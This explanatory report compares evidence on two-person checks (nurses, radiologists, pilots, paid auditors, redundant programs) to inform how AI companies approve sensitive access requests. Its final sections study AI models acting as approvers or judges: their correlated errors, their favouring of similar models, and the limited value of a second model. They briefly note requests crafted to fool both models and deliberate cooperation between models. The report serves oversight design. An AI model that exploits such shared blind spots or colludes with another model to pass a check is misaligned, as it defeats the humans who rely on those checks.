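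Westbrook's article reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect a planted error when working in pairs. That figure apparently applies to each nurse individually, since each pair together caught 11% more errors than a nurse checking alone. Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

The nurses in the simulation encountered 640 planted errors in 1,160 doses. People who see errors this often probably stay more alert than an approver who sees one bad request a year, so simulations are more useful for comparing two ways of checking than for predicting how many errors either would catch in ordinary work.

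### AI in place of a second radiologist

Two radiologists traditionally read every screening mammogram, but there are too few radiologists. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this practice with AI-supported reading in a randomized Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it. Interim results showed a 44% cut in reading workload, which works out to about 1.1 readings per examination instead of two.

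The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading (HealthDay, 2026). The difference may be due to chance, but the result showed that the AI-supported method was not worse than double reading by more than the margin the researchers had allowed. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for double reading (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

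The AI support may have improved health less than it improved detection. Based on these percentages, screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but only about 11 fewer were found between screenings. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that the next screening would have found them in time, or that they would never have caused harm.

The trial is good evidence that a hospital can drop the second human reader for most mammograms if an AI has sorted them first. It doesn't show that one radiologist with AI beats two radiologists on the same image, because the images the AI scored as riskiest could still go to two readers. A radiologist still took part in every reading. The trial tested sorting, marking and reading together, so its results don't show how much each part contributed.

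The AI's marks also primed the radiologist's check, yet detection improved, perhaps because the marks pointed to possible trouble. An agent's summary that calls an invoice "routine" does the opposite by giving the reader a reason to stop looking. An image without marks might reassure a radiologist in the same way, and this effect might not show in the overall results.

### What nurses do on real wards

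Koyama and colleagues found only 13 studies that measured how double-checking affected errors in giving medicines or how often nurses did the checks. They rated three as good quality, and none of the 13 measured harm to patients. One of the good studies, in a Finnish hospital, followed 1,058 doses and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower when two nurses checked. But the nurses chose which doses to double-check, and those doses may have differed from the others in other ways.

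The largest experiment, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on Australian geriatric wards. Wards recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. By a related estimate, double-checking took 17 extra hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, or about 20 hours for each error avoided. The error counts came partly from voluntary reports, which miss many errors.

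Another trial, of insulin injections, counted errors differently in its two groups. Nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records of the single-check group. People report fewer errors than a search finds, so double-checking would have looked better even if it did nothing.

Westbrook and colleagues avoided these problems in a 2021 study. Trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital while they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared each dose with the patient's records. Hospital policy required independent double-checks for most medicines and prohibited nurses from sharing details before or during the check.

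| | Double-check mandatory | Double-check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double-check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete or no double-check | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses, double-checked | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, not double-checked | 71 | 37 |
| Odds of an error with a double-check, relative to without | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

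The nurses nearly always brought in a colleague when the rules required it, but they almost never followed the part of the rule meant to make the second check useful. A hospital that audited signatures would have recorded compliance above 90%. The error counts are high because they include small departures from procedure, and the reviewer rated most of the errors as minor.

Where double-checks were mandatory, they made no detectable difference to the odds of error. The result is less precise than the sample of 3,563 suggests, because only 231 doses didn't get a full double-check. The data are consistent with odds of error anywhere from a third lower to a fifth higher with a double-check.

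Where checks were optional, double-checked doses had fewer errors, mainly fewer dose errors. This may be partly because nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they weren't doing two things at once, and an undistracted nurse makes fewer mistakes with or without a colleague. A check may also work better when a nurse asks for it because she has a doubt. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for optional checks most often, which fits that explanation but doesn't rule out the effect of distraction.

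This is confounding, where something that influences the decision to double-check also influences the number of errors. It could distort the mandatory comparison too. If nurses skipped the check on doses they found easy, those doses would have had few errors anyway, and double-checking would look useless. If they skipped it when rushed, double-checking would look better than it is. The researchers adjusted for 13 factors, including experience, interruptions and time of day, but they couldn't adjust for a nurse's private sense that something was wrong.

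The study also could not show whether independent double-checks work, because the observers saw only 43. The researchers had to combine these with the primed checks, so their result effectively reflects primed checks.

### Evidence since then

One American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double-checks for most high-risk medicines. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) compared nearly 38,000 doses from before and after the change and found no difference in error rates or harm. However, the error rates came from incident reports, and a nurse working alone has no colleague to notice and report a mistake. Other changes on the unit during the 40 months studied could also have hidden a difference.

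People may check poorly even when they know researchers are watching. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation of giving opioids, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other items.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip double-checks. Nurses were interrupted, couldn't find a colleague, were short of time or thought the risk was low. Some hospitals raised compliance by combining training with visual reminders, or by using barcode systems to audit the checks. But the evaluations were few and inconsistent, and a rise in compliance may only mean that nurses signed the record more often.

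Westbrook now wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Her case is strong against requiring the primed checks that nurses actually perform, which took 6.4 minutes each in her ward study. It is weaker against requiring independent checks, since experienced nurses in her simulation caught many more errors with them. She replies that the nurses considered independent checks unworkable on a busy ward. An AI company can more easily require independent checks, because a request for model weights can usually wait five minutes, unlike many doses of painkiller.

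A British study may help settle the matter. Bradford Teaching Hospitals (2026) registered a plan to reduce routine double-checks in six clinical services and observe the effect on errors. The study runs until April 2028 and has no randomized comparison group. It is meant to prepare for a larger randomized trial.

### Pilots who watch each other

One of an airliner's two pilots flies while the other monitors the aircraft and the flying pilot's actions. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied how well this works on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 flights at three airlines and wrote down every departure from procedure he could see.

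He recorded 899 deviations, about 15 a flight. The crews caught and corrected, or at least discussed, only 18% of them. The rate was 35% for deviations in operating the aircraft, 14% for those in using checklists and 6% for lapses in monitoring. Most of the deviations were trivial. In a sample of the flights, 89% had no visible consequence, and the researchers estimated that the pilots deviated on well under 1% of their opportunities to do so.

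Berman's catch rate is lower than the 36% found in similar observations of airline flights and the 63% found in a simulator study. This is partly because he recorded very small deviations, which a sensible pilot might let pass. Dismukes and Berman also thought simulators don't fully reproduce the pressures of a working flight. Each flight had only one observer, so nobody could test whether a second would have recorded the same things.

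Whether the pilots caught a mistake depended heavily on how noticeable it was. They caught 25 of 33 failures to coordinate with air traffic control, where the controller can hear that something is wrong. Skipping a required verification usually has no visible effect, and the pilots caught only one of 113 such omissions.

Rank mattered too. When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1%. The observations don't show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or noticed them but kept quiet, though Dismukes and Berman mention that a first officer may worry about making the cockpit tense. Nurses can have the same difficulty. In Douglass's simulation, some second nurses falsely reassured a colleague who had voiced a doubt, or hurried her along.

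Crews on their first flight together made substantially more deviations than other crews. NIST suggests rotating approvers to prevent collusion, but approvers who have just met may also work together less smoothly.

### When both pilots trust the same machine

Two pilots can also share a source of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) by comparing two-person crews with people working alone. Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. It produces omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, and commission errors, where they follow the aid even though other instruments contradict it.

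Crews made commission and omission errors as often as people working alone did. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a trained person can question a strange instruction but has no prompt to look for a problem when an alarm fails to sound.

The crews had other information available and still did no better than one person. So giving Ben a supplier file that the agent can't edit may not be enough. It would be safer for him to check the file before he reads the agent's summary.

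### Two people in the cockpit

On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain was the only other person who could have taken over, and the co-pilot kept him out with a door that airlines had strengthened to stop hijackers.

Within days, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2015) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times or use an equivalent safeguard. When one pilot left to use the toilet, a flight attendant would usually come in. EASA called the measure temporary while investigators worked on the crash.

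The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected in its position paper *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) that the recommendation wasn't based on a proper assessment of threats and risks and that such crashes were extremely rare. OPSGROUP raised a practical objection, noting that flight attendants often learn to open the cockpit door in a five-minute exercise and then forget how.

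EASA relaxed its advice in July 2016, after asking those affected for feedback, and left each airline to assess the risk and decide for itself. A spokesman quoted by RTÉ summed up the assessment as "how well do you know your crew" and how well the airline controls its risks. The change put more weight on screening and supporting pilots, which EASA strengthened after the crash, and less on having a second person present.

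EASA changed its position again in May 2026. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restores two people in the cockpit at all times as the recommended, but not mandatory, approach. The main reason it gives is that if a pilot is incapacitated while alone behind a locked door, the aircraft may fly on for a long time with nobody watching it. EASA cites four serious events with one pilot in the cockpit, the latest on a Lufthansa flight in 2024. It also says that experience in countries with mandatory rules, including the United States, China and Japan, hasn't revealed new risks that outweigh the danger of leaving a pilot alone.

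That experience shows that the rule is tolerable, but not how many crashes it has prevented. Four events in about fifteen years are too few to compare airlines with and without the rule. Accident reports can establish that a pilot was alone, but someone still has to judge what a flight attendant would have changed.

EASA gives the second person in the cockpit modest duties, such as operating the door, staying clear of the controls and raising the alarm. A flight attendant who does this can let the captain back in if the co-pilot faints. If the co-pilot means to crash the plane, she would have to recognize what he was doing and open the door before he stopped her. She wouldn't meet the U.S. Air Force's standard for a two-person team, because nobody expects her to detect a wrong setting. The rule was adopted to guard against deliberate crashes, but it protects much better against a pilot falling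 ill.

### Which checks seem to help

Specific questions help more than a general instruction to check. ISMP describes a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for a different patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors when the checklist left out the patient's identity and 80% when it included a step to verify it. An approval screen with the question "Is this destination on the list for this project?" should therefore catch more errors than one with only "Approve?", at least for the errors its designer thought of.

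A separate source of information seems to matter at least as much as a separate person, because a confusing label can mislead both nurses. ISMP considers barcode scanning more reliable than another nurse for confirming the drug, dose and patient, and favors reserving human double-checks for a few high-risk tasks. Data that Koyama and colleagues cite from 12 rural hospitals are consistent with this, though the numbers are tiny. Nine of 10 errors reached patients despite a double-check, compared with four of 12 where nurses scanned barcodes.

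The evidence on who should do the checking is weaker. The finding that experienced nurses benefited from an independent partner while newer ones didn't comes from a single simulation, and the captains' higher catch rate comes from one observer's notes. Both findings are reasons to choose approvers who know the work and can safely contradict the requester, but neither shows how much protection that would provide.

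Apart from the Germanwings case, all of this evidence concerns honest mistakes. Nobody in the simulations lied to the second nurse, and nobody deliberately hid the tumors from the detection software. An AI company could gather some of the missing evidence on deception by slipping false requests for sensitive access, each with a plausible justification, into its approvers' ordinary work. The company would know which requests were false, as in a simulation, and the approvers would be as busy and bored as usual.

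## Studies of auditors paid by the firms they audit

The nurses and pilots in these studies gained nothing when a mistake got through, but an auditor hired by a factory can lose the factory's business by reporting honestly. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India.

### How a plant bought its own inspection

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits because ordinary inspections weren't controlling pollution. Each plant that could pollute heavily had to hire a certified audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler's chimney, and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator.

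Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and let the regulator revoke the firm's certificate for a false report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

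### The experiment

Working with the regulator, the researchers studied 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 in the ordinary system and randomly moved 233 into a new one, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
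3. Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

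Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for particles in smoke that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
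| Backcheck readings for particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The backchecks didn't cluster in that range, as they would have if plants had been carefully holding their emissions to that level. In the ordinary system, 59% of the backchecks found particles above the limit, while the auditors reported only 7% above it. The new system greatly reduced this false reporting but didn't end it.

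Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at the plants in the new system, so honest firms choosing to join it can't explain the improvement.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at those in the ordinary one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four researchers' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it came from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of rarely closing plants or cutting their power for small violations. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few plants in the ordinary system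 had extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

### Why the experiment can't separate the parts

Every plant in the new system received all the changes together, because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also argued that the changes depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, the business gained from a reputation for leniency would work against the backchecks. And random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

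When the bonuses began, reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its trend, with no similar jump in the ordinary system. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect, but the researchers didn't randomize who got one, so something else that changed that season could have contributed. Backchecks may also have helped, since audit firms in the ordinary system reported more accurately after one of their client plants had received a surprise visit.

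An AI company that copies only one part, such as assigning approvers at random, therefore can't expect the full effect.

### Bias that people don't notice

An auditor who invents a pollution reading knows he is doing it. Accountants more often face questions with no clear answer, such as what a rarely traded asset is worth. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

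*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 professional auditors. Each read five cases in which a company had pushed the limits of accounting rules. Auditors told to imagine that the company had hired them approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those told that they worked for an outside investor. Nobody was paying them to favor the company, and they had reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

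The researchers then ran two laboratory experiments with members of the public. In the first, each agent advised either the buyer or the seller of a company and then privately estimated its value. Agents earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

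Agents paid a flat fee were not clearly more or less biased than agents who earned more when their client got a better price. In the second experiment every agent earned a flat fee, and the two sides still disagreed by about $5 million. Moore and colleagues concluded that working for one side biases people more than the form of payment does. The evidence that payment matters less is thin, because each combination of role and payment had only about nine agents, too few to rule out a sizeable effect of payment. The agents had also seen their client's valuation first, which could have influenced them, although the bias remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

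These results seem to conflict with those from Gujarat, where better incentives made the same audit firms much more accurate. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A college can re-measure wastewater and show that an auditor was wrong, but no comparable measurement can show whether an engineer needs a model's weights. An AI company may find it easier to stop approvers from knowingly passing bad requests than from sincerely adopting the requester's view.

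### Enron's payments to Arthur Andersen

In 2000 Enron, an American energy company, paid Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and about $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The $52 million was under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the partners in Houston who handled the account.

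The Enron case shows how a conflict can arise, but it doesn't prove that Andersen's fees caused the bad audits. Enron also kept information from its auditors, and many companies paid large fees without a similar disaster. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but neither decision settled whether the fees had influenced the audits.

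### Credit ratings that borrowers pay for

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging borrowers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings before S&P switched. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose borrowers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

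Investors who compared the two agencies therefore lost a source of disagreement, even though the agencies still rated separately. The ratings may not have become less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that borrower-paid agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change, and argued that borrowers share more private information with agencies they hire.

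Defaults can help distinguish bias from better information. If an agency rates a borrower higher because it has good private information, that borrower shouldn't default more often than others with the same rating. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* found that rating agencies in India rated borrowers 0.3 notches higher (a notch is one step on the scale) if they also bought the agency's other services. These borrowers defaulted more often than others with the same rating, and both effects grew with the amount paid. Borrowers weren't randomly assigned to buy these services, but the pattern is hard to explain by better information alone.

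Charging investors instead doesn't remove the problem. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (2024) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency funded by investors' subscriptions, gave more optimistic and less accurate ratings to companies whose bonds more of its clients held. Large investors may want generous ratings because they allow them to buy riskier bonds with higher returns. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that Egan-Jones was less accurate than S&P but at least as accurate as Fitch, both of which are paid by borrowers, which suggests that accuracy depends on more than who pays.

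### Reputation, liability and rotation

An auditor's reputation is worth money, so even an auditor paid by the firm it audits has a reason to be honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, looked for this effect among 17 audit firms in Gujarat's ordinary audit system. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the backchecks found, though for eight of these the gap could have been due to chance. The more accurate firms seemed to earn more, although the evidence for this is weak because there were so few firms. Their clients also faced fewer costly penalties. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hire a trusted auditor to show the regulator that they have nothing to hide. Even if this is right, the dirtiest plants have no reason to hire honest auditors.

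Auditors can also face lawsuits or lose their licences. The former Andersen staff rejected nearly three-quarters of the doubtful accounts they read, and fear of sharing their old firm's fate may have been one reason. But everyone in that experiment had worked at Andersen, so it can't show how much the fear mattered. In Gujarat, the threat of losing a certificate wasn't enough to make auditors report accurately.

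Another proposal is to rotate auditors before they get too close to a client. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported making this mandatory in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it. American rules instead require the partner in charge of an audit to change periodically. Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied US companies from 2008 to 2014 in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look helped.

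In 2016 the European Union required banks, insurers and large listed companies to change audit firms, partly to give smaller firms a chance. According to *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment*, however, bigger firms may be better equipped to compete for clients who have to switch. New firms also have to learn a client's books, and Dutch audits were more likely to contain errors in the first year after the change. The debate is far from settled. Florio (2024) reviewed 128 studies of mandatory rotation in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*.

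Rotation rules such as Gujarat's three-year limit force a plant to replace its auditor, but if the plant picks the replacement, the new auditor has the same reason to please it.

### Separate judgments and a shared paymaster

Two approvers who work in different buildings, use different evidence and never see each other's answers can still both approve a bad decision if the same party rewards them and they would lose money by refusing.

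In Gujarat, changing the incentives of one auditor did more to reduce missed violations than adding a second could have done. In the ordinary system, about 44% of readings were really above the limit, and auditors passed roughly 65% of those as clean. If each plant had also hired a second auditor on the same terms, and the two had erred independently, about 42% of violations would still have got past both. The real figure would probably have been closer to 65%, since both auditors would have wanted the plant's business the next year. A single auditor in the new system missed only about 14%. These percentages are approximate, partly because pollution can change between an audit and a backcheck, but the difference is large.

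A security officer and a research manager at an AI company might review a request separately, but if both get a bonus when a model launches on time, they share a reason to approve the request. Boeing employees who approved the company's designs on the regulator's behalf could face similar pressure, and so can outside evaluators who depend on AI developers for access.

### Which remedies have experimental support

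| Remedy | Kind of evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, backchecks and accuracy bonuses together | Randomized field experiment | 80% fewer false compliance reports |
| Accuracy bonuses alone | Timing of the bonuses in Gujarat | Reporting probably improved |
| Backchecks alone | Non-random comparison in Gujarat | Reporting may have improved |
| Random assignment alone, or central payment alone | Argument | Probably not enough |
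| Making investors pay for ratings | Observational studies | The conflict changes but doesn't disappear |
| Stopping auditors from selling other services to clients | Observational study of Indian ratings | Such sales go with inflated ratings, but this doesn't test a ban |
| Changing the partner in charge | Observational study of US audits | Little benefit |
| Disclosing the conflict | Argument | May make bias worse |

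The last row comes from a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore. According to Management And Accounting Web's summary, they argued that investors can't judge how much to discount a conflicted opinion, and that disclosing a conflict could increase an auditor's bias. They also rejected penalties as the solution, arguing that people can't control a bias even when they try. The results from Gujarat suggest that this is too pessimistic where someone can measure the right answer.

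The full package cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300. They warned that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat expanded the reforms in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who inspects a plant, and industry pays a fixed price. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules in August that also call for random assignment and bar auditors from reviewing their own consulting work. But the rules leave the fees and the method of payment to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that a project's owner assigns. If that clause lets owners choose their auditors in practice, it could bring back the conflict of interest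 that the experiment was designed to remove.

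## Experiments on whether AI approvers make the same mistakes

An AI approver has no client whose business it could lose, but it may have been trained on much the same text, and by much the same methods, as the agent it checks. In one recent test of leading models from three companies, when one model made an error, another made the same error more than half the time. Engineers first encountered this problem in ordinary software, long before anyone proposed AI approvers.

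### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

By the mid-1980s engineers were already using the method that Eckhardt and Lee analyzed, in which programmers separately write their own versions of the same program. Swedish State Railways controlled its signals with two such programs and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. This is effectively a two-key rule, and it fails dangerously only if both programs make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

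Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before running on a million more. The programs failed on about 0.07% of those cases on average, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and on two cases eight programs failed.

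Some of the shared mistakes look simple in hindsight. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those angles. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. The common faults turned up at both universities, so copying between classmates can't explain them. Eckhardt and Lee's theory of shared hard cases fits these results well.

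Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist and leading supporter of the method, and some of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own experiment, with six programs in six languages, identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently. They added that a NASA group, which included one of the critics, had found dependent failures in programs developed by a method similar to the critics'.

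That reply comes from one side of the dispute, but its statistical argument is convincing. It doesn't show how strong the correlation would be in a large system written by professionals, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that it did. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later suggested that minor changes to the development environment would do little to prevent the faults that cause correlated failures.

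### The same task for AI agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the missile specification to AI agents. They varied the model, the agent software and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the trial cases. Of these programs, 27 never failed in a million tests. Two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

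Using different agent software reduced identical failures only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent software failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of pairs from different agent software.

Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. Voting did help, but one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Roughly a third of the three-program groups still failed, on about 416 cases each. The worst group failed on 419, so nearly all of the failing groups probably had the same common fault in at least two of their three programs, and voting removed only the less common faults.

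Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether programs written by language models fail independently, using 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

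### How often models choose the same wrong answer

The largest comparison of language models' errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In a collection of 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing. In another collection of 349 models, where most questions had more options, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

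The factors that predicted agreement differed between the two collections. In the smaller one, models from the same developer agreed about two percentage points more often, and models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. In the larger one, accuracy added about five points, a shared developer seven and a shared architecture eight. Buying the second model from another company should therefore help somewhat, but two very good models may still make similar mistakes.

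Some of this agreement occurs because certain wrong answers attract models in general. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that corrects for this, using other models to estimate how attractive each wrong answer is. But the cause makes little difference to someone relying on a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

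A company needs to know how often both approvers err on the same request. It can't use these agreement rates directly in the formula for the chance that both miss, because two approvers who can only say yes or no always agree when both err.

### Approvers that favor models like themselves

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right, which says little about their mistakes. Their measure, called CAPA, takes three steps:

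1. **Observed agreement.** For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. Then average over all questions. Two models that are split 49–51 and 51–49 between two options count as agreeing about half the time, even though their top choices differ.
2. **Agreement by chance.** Work out how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If each is right 80% of the time on four-option questions, both are right on 64%. Both are wrong on 4%, and they pick the same wrong option on a third of those, so the total is 65.3%.
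3. **Scaling.** Subtract chance agreement from observed agreement, and divide by the most that the difference could be. If the two models actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were correct. This is close to what an AI approver does. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' real accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

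AI judges may overrate similar models without favoring them. A judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will accept it from any model, and similar models give that answer more often. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when judges rated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Models may also prefer their own style. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text and found that they tended to favor their own outputs. Among Qwen-based models, nine of 12 comparisons also suggested a preference for outputs from other models in the family. But a judge might prefer its own family's answers because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that simple comparisons can mistake this for bias. Barring models from approving proposals from their own family seems prudent,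 though the size of the bias in real approvals is unknown.

### What a second model adds

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between AI judges' errors by asking the judges which answer in each pair was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Smaller open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small model's errors was 0.07.

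The table applies these figures to 1,000 bad and 1,000 good requests, when every approver has to consent.

| Approvers | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One leading model | 80 | 80 |
| Two leading models, if their errors were independent | 6 | 154 |
| Two leading models, with a correlation of 0.56 | 48 | 112 |
| One leading model and one small model, with a correlation of 0.07 | 36 | 384 |

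The second leading model stops 32 of the 80 bad requests that the first lets through. It would stop 74 if its errors were independent of the first model's. Although the small model makes four times as many errors as the second leading model, it stops slightly more of the 80 because its errors differ more from the first model's. But it would also refuse more than a third of all good requests, which few companies would tolerate.

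These figures assume that the models err as often on access requests as on choosing the better of two answers, equally often on good and bad requests, and with the same correlation on both. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation (0.42 to 0.68) corresponds to a range of 37 to 56 bad approvals for the two leading models. The calculation doesn't cover requests designed to fool both models, or models that cooperate deliberately.

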